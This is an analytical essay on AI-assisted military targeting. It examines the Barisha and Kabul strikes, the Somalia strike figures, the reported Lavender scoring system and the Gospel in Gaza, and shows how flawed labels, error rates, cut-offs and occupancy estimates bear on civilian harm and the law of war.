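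US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, treated the failure to stop as a sign of hostility. Its spokesman, Bill Urban, said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that a driver with no reason to be there would have stopped and turned round, whereas this one accelerated towards the helicopter. Dana Pittard, a retired general, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but found the driver's reaction understandable, since a man who sees a shot at night may speed up. Nearly any driver, hostile or not, would still be moving two seconds after a warning, so the failure to stop was weak evidence of hostility.

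The forces fired again after the men left the van. Urban said the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands. Barakat said one of his friends had collapsed with shrapnel in his legs, and Barakat was holding his head when the second attack came. If that is right, and the crew could see it, the wounded man may have been out of combat and protected. Urban added that the men would not have seemed threatening if they had run the other way. But the researcher Thomas Gregory told NPR that soldiers in other cases had mistaken fleeing civilians for escaping combatants and attacked them. If soldiers treat running in either direction as hostile, the direction does very little to distinguish combatants from civilians.

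A pilot also judged that "secondary explosions" from the van meant weapons were on board. The later report could not establish what had exploded. The military found no weapons, and in a 2020 email an official acknowledged that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to initial reports.

Central Command nevertheless rejected Barakat's claim without interviewing him and classified the men as enemy combatants. An analyst who worked on the report recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence supporting that classification, but Central Command later found no record of one. The Zomia Center, a group that represents victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but, as Shabibi reports, never released the results. The available evidence suggests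 that the three men were civilians, but the official finding is still that they were combatants.

### What a display could have added at Barisha

Maven may have worked correctly here. An aid that did more than detect vehicles could have shown the van's track and speed before and after the warning shots, which would have tested Urban's claim about acceleration. It could also have estimated how long the van would take to reach the troops and listed what nobody had observed, such as a weapon, a shot from the van or an earlier visit to the compound. After the explosion, it could have displayed "cause unknown".

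No camera could have shown why the men were on that road, what they understood by the shots, or whether the van carried a bomb. The commander would probably have learned nothing new from the words "purpose unknown", and he had troops on the ground to protect. Time mattered more than such a label. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres it travelled before anyone warned it. If Maven detected the van before that stretch, a prompt to warn earlier might have given the driver a chance to stop, and a failure to stop would then have been stronger evidence of a threat.

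### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces were looking for another attacker while they finished evacuating the city. They had received more than 60 intelligence reports in 36 hours, some of them conflicting, according to U.S. Central Command (2021). One threat involved a white Toyota Corolla, and drones followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid organisation. A Reaper drone then fired a Hellfire missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children. The youngest was two, according to a list published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. Kraus notes that Maven played no part.

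U.S. Central Command announced that day that it had removed an imminent threat, and cited "significant secondary explosions" as evidence. In September it admitted it had been wrong. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The Pentagon classified the full report, so the chain of inference below combines Said's public findings with other accounts. Several of the innocent explanations come from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

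| What the watchers saw | How they read it | The innocent alternative | What an aid could have displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a supposed ISIS compound | The car in the intelligence | It is Afghanistan's commonest car, and they had misidentified the compound | How many similar cars were about; who identified the compound, when and from what source |
| The driver's boss handing him a laptop bag | A match with the airport bombing | An ordinary work bag | How many other people nearby carried such bags |
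| Heavy, jug-like containers going into the car | Explosives | Water for a house with an erratic supply | "Containers, contents unknown" |
| A second explosion after the missile hit | Proof of a bomb | A propane tank next to the car | "Cause unknown" |

ABC News reported that the explanation in the last row came from General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of Central Command. It could have affected only the public account, since the strike was over. The other three rows cover the hours when somebody could still have changed the decision.

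Said attributed the error to execution mistakes, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Each observation was real, but once the watchers had connected the car with ISIS, later observations fitted both an ordinary working day and preparations for an attack.

Invented numbers show how much can depend on two readings. Suppose 1,000 white Corollas were on Kabul's roads and one of them carried a bomb, so that the odds for any particular car were 1 to 999. Each observation multiplies those odds by how many times likelier it is for the bomber's car than for an innocent one. Let the factor be 50 for a stop at a real ISIS compound, 2 for a laptop bag and 100 for containers that somebody has identified as explosives. Then

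(1/999) × 50 × 2 × 100 ≈ 10,

or a probability of about 91 per cent. If the compound was an ordinary building, its factor drops to 1. If the containers were only heavy jugs, which a householder might also carry, their factor might be 2. The odds are now

(1/999) × 1 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.004,

a probability of about 0.4 per cent. The video is the same in both calculations. The first result is also too high if the watchers took the jugs for explosives because the car had stopped at a suspect compound, since that counts the compound twice.

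### Why the review found no violation

Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He said the assessment behind the strike "was not unreasonable. It just turned out to be incorrect" (quoted in Dawn, *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*). He asked people to judge the decision in context, since it was made days after a deadly bombing and amid many warnings.

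An honest mistake is not always a reasonable one, and this mistake is easier to accept as reasonable for the person who approved the strike than for the whole process. A commander who hears "explosives" from a competent team may reasonably believe it, even if the team mistook a jug for a bomb on weak evidence. Each person's belief can then look reasonable even though the conclusion is poorly supported. The Intercept (2021) noted that Said did not share the specific intelligence that had led the drones to Ahmadi, so outsiders cannot check how strong the original evidence was.

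A decision aid that kept observations separate from interpretations could have helped here. The commander would still have seen "container" in the record, with "explosives" beside it as somebody's hypothesis. The aid could also have compared the car's stops with the addresses of aid organisations, if the armed forces held them. It could not have shown what was in the jugs or what Ahmadi intended. But the watchers had eight hours to question the first identification, while the troops at Barisha had about a minute.

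Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. He may be right, since people who believe an attack is imminent can see a doubt and still discount it. But he was judging communication among people who already shared a theory. A separate team assigned to argue that the driver was innocent might have had more effect.

Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested, and one member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The claim is hard to accept for the misreading of Ahmadi's behaviour, because a model that correctly labelled the car, the bag and the containers would not have corrected it. The claim is more plausible for the bystanders. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that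 the inspector general found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the strike. A model that found a shepherd in under a second might have flagged the child too, and an alert could have led somebody to reconsider proportionality or call off the attack. But the early models were often wrong, so the alert might also have been one among many false ones.

### Somalia before and after Maven

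A larger set of strikes might be a better test of whether Maven helped or hurt. Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures that Airwars compiled and The Intercept published for the two years on either side.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
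| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose faster than strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. Because the totals are small, a few very deadly attacks could change the figure of 19 considerably.

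These numbers do not show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. The military also began using private contractors more.

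Looser rules alone could produce the same pattern. If commanders who once required 95 per cent certainty begin to accept 80, they approve more strikes, and the added strikes are the more doubtful ones. Both the number of attacks and the share that harm civilians can then rise even if nobody uses the software, and operators in Somalia made little use of it at first. Maven could also have contributed by supplying more possible targets, and the two causes could have reinforced each other. The difficulty of separating them also defeats the claim that Maven made the campaign more precise. The Intercept found no evidence for that either.

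Separating the causes would require a record of which strikes used Maven, what it displayed and which rules applied. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and may not always know. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Central Command says it has "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported a strike that killed a student in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

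## Lavender: a score for membership of an armed group

At Barisha and Kabul, people judged the occupants of one vehicle by watching it for minutes or hours. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to make a comparable judgment about almost everyone. It scored residents on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. The military disputes their account.

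### What the officers described

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on known operatives. It then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else and rated almost every person from 1 to 100. Anyone whose rating passed a cut-off became a potential target.

According to the officers, in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long investigation of each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it made every operative of the group's military wing, whatever his rank, a target who could be bombed at home. Investigating tens of thousands of people in the same way would have taken too long. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of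 the list, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a rating.

One senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He checked only that the target was a man, often from a voice recording, because the military wings have no women. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. stressed that the total depended on the cut-off score, which officers lowered on days when they ran out of targets. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when they reached home. An officer could then approve an attack, within a preset limit on civilian deaths.

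Some of these details have less support than later retellings suggest. The 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own routine. The figure of 37,000 came from four of the six officers and is the number of people marked, not people attacked. The officers also disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two, while others said general use of Lavender began after about two weeks and the tracking list grew later still.

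### The military's account

+972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied to the newspaper's questions, as Fortune (2024) reported. The IDF released a longer statement in June (IDF, 2024) and last updated it on 19 October 2026.

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people by their likeness to known operatives | A "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence |
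| Status of its output | A list that officers had to treat almost as an order | "Not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is male | An analyst investigates, an intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides on the strike |
| Cut-off | Officers moved it according to the demand for targets | No mention of a score or cut-off |
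| Errors | About 10 per cent, known in advance | No figure, but the tools are said to reduce errors |

The two accounts of human review could both be accurate, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. The conflict over prediction is sharper. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that his staff set the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. The IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture unless the tool had gone out of use.

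Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the competing claims without access to the systems.

Later reporting has added witnesses but little independent confirmation. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the military's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian casualties. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) reports that some of this testimony had already appeared in the magazine's investigations and in the Guardian.

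The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served. Three weeks later, it called them junior intelligence personnel in a detailed rebuttal (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026). The IDF again denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

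Other reporting partly supports the military's account. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reports that an analyst vets the software's recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. But that description concerns tunnels, rockets and similar targets, and may not apply to junior operatives. None of these accounts includes Lavender's test results or a record of its cut-offs.

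### Who counts as a member

Even a perfect estimate of the chance that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing would leave a legal question open. A state's soldiers enlist, so their membership is recorded, but armed groups seldom keep public rolls. Some, like Hamas, also run a government with clerks, police and rescue crews.

In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that limits membership of an armed group to people with a "continuous combat function". These are people whose lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities. A rocket crew and its commander qualify. A recruiter, financier or propagandist remains a civilian, even if he works for the group every day, unless he also has a combat role.

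The US manual defines membership more broadly than the ICRC does. It permits attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group engaged in hostilities, because they share the group's hostile intent. Evidence of functional membership includes following the group's orders and doing work that a member of a state's armed forces would normally do. A full-time cook for the armed wing could therefore be a lawful target under the US test but would usually be a civilian under the ICRC's.

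Supporters of the American view point out that an army cook is a lawful target, so the ICRC's test gives armed groups an advantage over the state forces fighting them. This complaint about inequality is fair, but the ICRC's test has a practical strength. When a group has no uniforms or enlistment papers, it is hard to tell who belongs to it, and a combat role gives the attacker something definite to look for. Neither test makes a person a target merely for working in a government that the group runs.

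Israel's stated rule is closer to the American one. The IDF treats people "identified as members of an organized armed group" as lawful targets and does not mention any limit based on a person's function. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court instead classed militants as civilians who lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. It also required thoroughly verified information about each person's identity and activity.

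One of +972's sources asked whether a man who helps Hamas in various ways but draws no salary from it is an operative, and whether someone who has left the organisation still counts as one. The first question involves uncertainty about what "operative" means. The second also depends on whether the information is current, since a record of past membership may be correct but out of date. A single rating cannot distinguish someone who is probably a fighter from someone who is certainly a helper.

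### What the model learns from its labels

Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers use it when they have a list of confirmed cases and a large population that nobody has checked. The model learns to separate people on the list from people who are not on it. It cannot learn directly to separate members from civilians, because some of the unchecked people are members whom the military hasn't found.

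The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to convert one into the other. If *x* stands for everything recorded about a person, then

P(member | *x*) = P(on the list | *x*) / *c*,

where *c* is the share of all members who are on the list. If the list contains one member in five, *c* is 0.2, and a person with a 16 per cent chance of being on the list has an 80 per cent chance of being a member.

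The formula works only if everyone on the list is a member and the list is a random sample of members. The officers' accounts cast doubt on both conditions. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The members on the list were therefore probably more senior than the people the army wanted to find, and a commander's brother may resemble a commander more closely than a new recruit does.

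If developers label civil defence workers, who have special legal protection, as operatives, they train the model on a disputed legal judgment as if it were fact. The model then gives higher ratings to people with similar calls and movements, many of whom may have no link to Hamas. The source warned of this and said the problem would remain even if one thought the civil defence workers deserved to be targets.

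Testing will not reveal the problem if the testers use the same definition. Suppose they check 300 marked people and find that 270 are affiliated with Hamas, but 40 of the 270 are police or civil defence workers. The system is 90 per cent accurate at finding people affiliated with Hamas but only 77 per cent accurate at finding members of the military wing. The reporting on Lavender does not make clear which of these the army measured. It describes the army's check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but describes the 10 per cent who failed it as people outside the military wing.

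The meaning of a rating of 80 is also unclear. The officers described the rating as a likelihood. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a research paper on Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock calls it a probability of membership in, or closeness to, a militant group. Her co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, describes it as a statistical similarity converted to a scale of 1 to 100. Unless somebody had calibrated the scale, a person rated 80 did not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to, or being close to, such a group.

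War can also change how strongly a feature indicates membership. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender and suggests frequent changes of address as one sign of militancy. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. Suppose that before the war 30 per cent of members and 3 per cent of other residents had recently moved. A recent move would then have multiplied the odds of membership by ten. If the figures after the order were 90 and 80 per cent, it would have multiplied them by only about 1.1. A model trained on the earlier data would give a recent move too much weight until somebody retrained it. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used this feature, or whether its developers updated it.

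### What "10 per cent error" means

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 belong to an armed group. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 90 per cent of the members, or 27,000 people. If the test also has 90 per cent specificity, it correctly clears 90 per cent of the 970,000 non-members but wrongly flags the other 10 per cent, or 97,000 people. Only about 22 per cent of those flagged are members. This share is low because the base rate is low: members make up 3 per cent of the population, so even a modest error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than the group has members.

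"10 per cent error" can also mean that 10 per cent of the people flagged were flagged wrongly. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, so that would be about 3,700 mistakes.

| | 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, invented population | 10% of flagged people wrong, reported total |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 124,000 | 37,000 |
| Members among them | 27,000 | 33,300 |
| Others among them | 97,000 | 3,700 |
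| Share who are members | 22% | 90% |

The officers' account fits the right-hand column, because the staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already selected. Critics who apply the 22 per cent to Lavender are therefore misreading the report. But such a sample cannot show how many members the system missed. It also has a margin of error. If the staff checked 300 people and found that Lavender had identified 270 correctly, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87 to 93 per cent.

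The right-hand column also implies that Lavender was very selective. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were members, it would have wrongly marked only about one non-member in 600. For 33,300 marks to be correct, there must also have been at least 33,300 members. The IDF puts Hamas's strength at "tens of thousands", which could be more or fewer than that. With 30,000 members, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 marks, or 19 per cent, would have been wrong.

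Writers often blur these meanings. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) calls the figure an "identification error margin", which could mean either. Even a careful legal article by Renato Wolf, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, first defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a method wrongly classifies as targets, then later uses the phrase for the share of people classified as targets who are not targets.

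### A cut-off that moves

The army reportedly took its sample about two weeks into the war, and the published account does not link it to the cut-off that produced 37,000 names. This matters because lowering the cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them. Suppose a strict cut-off marks 20,000 people, of whom 90 per cent are members, and a lower one adds 17,000, of whom 60 per cent are members. The full list of 37,000 then contains 8,800 people who are not members, or 24 per cent, but an officer may still remember the system as 90 per cent accurate.

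For the people added last, the chance of a mistake is 40 per cent. An average error rate for the whole list hides their different level of risk, and the law protects each of them individually. One source said the army's protocol was to go ahead without certainty about a particular person because "statistically it's fine". A shortage of targets does not justify accepting more doubt, because the death of a wrongly marked man is just as serious when targets are scarce.

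B. also said that on some days the army widened its definition of an operative, and that the system then listed police and civil defence workers. A wider definition changes the category itself, while a lower cut-off accepts weaker evidence that someone belongs to it. Both make the list longer, and an officer who sees only names and ratings cannot tell which has happened.

### Checks at each stage

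Wolf uses the account of Lavender as an illustration and takes no position on whether it is accurate. He asks what an attacker could check apart from the final human approval, and works through the use of a decision aid in three stages.

The first step is legal qualification, in which somebody decides which classes of people are lawful targets. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender made this decision, and concludes that the aid does not change which precautions are necessary. That conclusion seems premature if the aid learns from examples. The training list puts the lawyers' definition into practice, so a lawyer would need to inspect the list, or a sample of it, to check that it matches the definition.

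Most of his proposals concern classification, the stage that sorts individuals into targets and non-targets. An armed force can compare the aid's errors with those of a slower human method and examine the features the aid uses. Some features, such as carrying ammunition for the group, are themselves the reason a person may be attacked. Others are proxies, such as wearing a uniform or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Weak proxies can be informative in combination, but somebody has to measure how often the combination is wrong.

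Wolf judges every further precaution on the basis of that measurement. He considers a precaution feasible, and so legally required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Halving the errors spares 100 people if 200 in every 1,000 marked are not targets, but only five if 10 are not, which makes a burdensome measure harder to justify. A strict cut-off also has a military disadvantage, because it can miss many targets. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who show every feature are targets, but a list limited to those people leaves out half of all targets.

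A human reviewer can then ask whether the data look right, or check a feature that the model has not used. The reported check that a target was male did the second, but it could not catch any man marked by mistake. Still, every woman on the list was a known error, so a running count of rejected women would have given officers a warning about how often Lavender was also wrong about men.

In the last stage, identification and location, an attacker has to establish that the person in a particular place is the one on the list. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The army's sample may have missed these errors if the army checked only whether the named person was affiliated with Hamas. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers in *NAZA* said the words "daddy's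 home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. A child's greeting may be good evidence that a father has arrived without being evidence that he is a fighter.

Wolf's checks at this stage resemble those for classification. An armed force should know how often its tracker reports a target at home when he is elsewhere, and a face may identify him better than a phone. As with the truck at the warehouse, the probabilities multiply. If it is 90 per cent likely that the marked man is a member, 90 per cent likely that he still has the phone and 90 per cent likely that he is in the house when the bomb lands, the chance of hitting a member is only 73 per cent.

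More checking takes time, and one of +972's sources said that a junior militant was not worth an officer's effort. 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The longer reviews would occupy 100 analysts for roughly a week, working 62 hours each. An army at the start of a war might not have 100 trained analysts available. But it could also attack fewer people. The extra review would then slow the campaign, and applying Wolf's test would mean weighing that slower pace against the civilians spared.

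### Human analysts make mistakes too

B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a point, because grief and exhaustion affect human judgment, and two analysts may reach different conclusions from the same file. A model applies the same calculation to everyone, and its developers can test it on thousands of past cases. Wolf likewise sees no intrinsic reason why an aid must produce more false positives than people do.

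Testing whether Lavender did better than analysts would require giving both the same files and comparing their results with reliable later evidence about who was a member. No such comparison is public. The army's earlier investigations of senior commanders are a poor substitute, because the army knew much more about those men and spent far longer on each.

A consistent model also repeats its errors. If analysts make unrelated mistakes, a second analyst may catch what the first one missed. A model that misinterprets data from shared phones will do so throughout Gaza, and running it again will give the same result. According to the officers, the system was not applied consistently either, since a man could be safe one day and a target the next with the same rating.

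A lower error rate can still mean more deaths. Suppose analysts working alone identify 500 targets and get 20 per cent wrong, which is 100 people. An aid with half that error rate that marks 37,000 people makes 3,700 mistakes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that accuracy is not the same as restraint, and that more precise targeting makes many more attacks possible. His argument depends on what the army would have done without the software. The aid increased the harm if the army would otherwise have made fewer strikes, but it might have reduced the harm if the army would have bombed the same neighbourhoods with less information. One of +972's sources, who called the junior operatives "garbage targets", still considered attacking them more ethical than the army's destruction of high-rise buildings for deterrence.

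A score is most defensible as a prompt for an analyst to look for separate evidence. If such an analyst caught 80 per cent of the 3,700 mistakes, 740 would remain. This process is close to the one the IDF says its rules require, but the officers say it did not happen for junior operatives early in the war.

A better display would probably have changed little for those officers, who had permission to accept the list, constant pressure for more targets and no duty to investigate. It might have mattered more to whoever approved the list and set the cut-off. In the invented example above, lowering the cut-off adds 10,200 members and 6,800 other people to the list, and a commander who saw both numbers would at least have known what he was approving. An analyst with time to investigate would instead need to see the person's supposed role in the group, the evidence for it, and when someone last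 confirmed who was carrying the phone.

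## Buildings in Gaza: the Gospel and estimates of civilian harm

The Israeli military used Lavender to rate people and another system, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), to propose places to attack. Before attacking a building, an attacker has to establish what people use it for as well as who is inside. The attack may kill everyone there, including people who are not targets.

### What the Gospel proposes

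The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms. The algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One image model searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. The IDF says the Gospel suggests objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation", which an analyst must then examine independently.

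Accounts differ on whether the Gospel recommends people as targets as well as buildings. Human Rights Watch treats it as a tool for targeting structures. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who once advised the Israeli military, said the system's recommendations could include individual fighters.

Nobody disputes that the army now produces targets faster. In +972 Magazine's late-2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a former chief of staff recalls that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based targets division produced 100 a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked at most about 120 a day, and intelligence officers said that even at that rate the air force ran out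 of targets with military value. One member of the division said its staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

Before this expansion, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, according to the Post. An analyst could still view the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who doesn't know that an algorithm produced a finding has no reason to ask how often the algorithm is wrong.

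### When a link makes a building a target

A "military affiliation" is a much weaker standard than the two-part test in Article 52(2), which requires an effective contribution to military action and a definite military advantage.

| The link | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A fighter lives there | Whether anyone does anything military in the house, and whether he is at home |
| An armed group stored rockets in the basement | Whether the rockets are still there |
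| The group's press office rents a floor | Whether publicity contributes to military action, and whether one floor makes the whole tower a target |
| The group keeps its money there | Whether paying for a war counts as contributing to military action |

A fighter may be a lawful target in his own home, but the house does not become a military objective merely because he sleeps there. If an attack on him destroys it, that damage is civilian harm. +972 Magazine's sources said there was no military activity in most of the homes the army attacked. On 10 October 2023, an air strike on an apartment building in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time, so an attack aimed at him could not have succeeded even though he was correctly linked to the building. No published evidence shows whether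 the Gospel proposed that building as a target.

The IDF's public summary of its targeting rules defines a military objective by its effective contribution to military action. It does not mention the treaty's second requirement, that attacking the object must offer a definite military advantage. Commanders do assess military advantage later, when they judge proportionality, but the treaty requires that advantage before proportionality is considered. A building whose destruction would bring no military advantage is therefore not a lawful target, even if it is empty.

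### "Power targets" and objects that sustain a war

The Israeli military uses the term "power targets" for high-rises, residential towers and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. By its own count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war. Three intelligence sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the aim was to make civilians pressure Hamas. One said superiors asked for towers with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", such as a spokesman's office or a place where operatives met.

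The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. Another source agreed that the army never hits a high-rise without something it can define as a military target. The two sides therefore agree that the buildings usually had some link to a military target, but disagree about whether that link justified bringing them down.

If the aim was to frighten residents into turning against Hamas, the law is fairly clear, because political pressure is not a military advantage and the Protocol prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A decision aid could not have displayed that aim, because it would have been part of its users' policy.

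The case is harder when the attacker really does want to destroy the press office. After NATO bombed Serbian state television in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that a broadcaster that only spreads propaganda in support of a war is not a legitimate target. It could become one if it also served as part of the military's communications network, which an image of the studio would not show.

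This problem arises more generally with objects that fund an enemy. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight as contributing to "military action". The usual example is the Confederacy's cotton, which paid for most of its weapons in the American Civil War. American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil tankers and cash stores in 2015 and 2016 on similar reasoning. Supporters of this interpretation argue that losing income may weaken an armed group more than losing a rocket depot.

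The ICRC and many lawyers reject this interpretation. Oil contributes to the fighting only after it is sold, the income is budgeted and weapons are bought, and the same income may also pay for teachers. If raising money for the war were enough to make something a lawful target, a bakery that paid taxes to Hamas could be one. The ICRC's reading seems better, since the treaty refers to military action and not to the war effort as a whole, but the United States has held the opposing view for decades.

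Lawyers also disagree about whether a headquarters on one floor makes the whole tower a military objective, or whether the other floors remain civilian and damage to them counts as incidental. Both disputes are about law, so an analyst could be certain that Hamas rented the tenth floor and still not know whether the tower was a lawful target. As with the trucks carrying flour to fighters, a mistaken reading of the law would affect every tower listed for the same reason. An aid could have helped a legal adviser by grouping those towers and showing the supposed military use of each, but it would have made little difference to officers who already regarded the floor as an excuse to strike the tower.

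### Counting the people inside

Five of +972's sources said that the file on a private home includes the number of civilians an attack may kill. One said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Other accounts of how the military arrived at such numbers make that claim hard to believe.

A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula:

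occupancy = people now in the district / people estimated to live there

The unit estimated the number of people present from the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and analysts could pass the building to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the formula did not account for children without phones, or for phones that were switched off or out of power.

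Human Rights Watch describes a related system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many residents had left. In May 2024 the organisation found data for the same 620 blocks in the source code of the military's evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used them.

The formula is likely to underestimate occupancy in some cases and overestimate it in others. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so many phones were dead. If half a district's residents remain and half of their phones have no power, the formula gives 25 per cent and a green light, even if the software otherwise converts phones to people correctly. An old census can make the estimate too high. Suppose a district had 10,000 residents at the census and 13,000 when the war began, and 3,250 remain. The true occupancy is 25 per cent, but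 the formula gives 32.5 per cent. For a block of flats built after the census, however, the records might show no residents.

Even an accurate occupancy figure for the district would not show how many people are in one building. If four buildings each housed 40 people before the war and 40 people remain in total, occupancy is 25 per cent whether there are ten in each building or all 40 are sheltering in one. The military also chose when to attack operatives' homes. An operative who has come home for the night probably has his family with him, so the district average is likely to be too low for his house then.

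Displaced people make pre-war figures even less reliable. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Al-Mohandseen building in central Gaza, within the area it had told northern residents to flee to. Displaced families were sheltering there, according to testimonies in +972 Magazine. Rescuers recovered between 30 and 45 bodies on the first day, and journalists estimated that more than 150 people had died. There is no evidence that the military used the phone formula for this strike, but a count of the building's registered residents would have missed those families.

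A building with a green light may still have people in it. If the 50 buildings in the soldier's account had each housed 40 people, occupancy of 25 per cent would have left 500 people inside them. An aid could have shown a range for each building, such as 5 to 40 people, with a note that nobody had checked the building except through phone data. That might have prompted someone to look again. The soldier thought that without the software the military might have phoned residents to ask whether they were home, which would have taken far longer but given a better answer.

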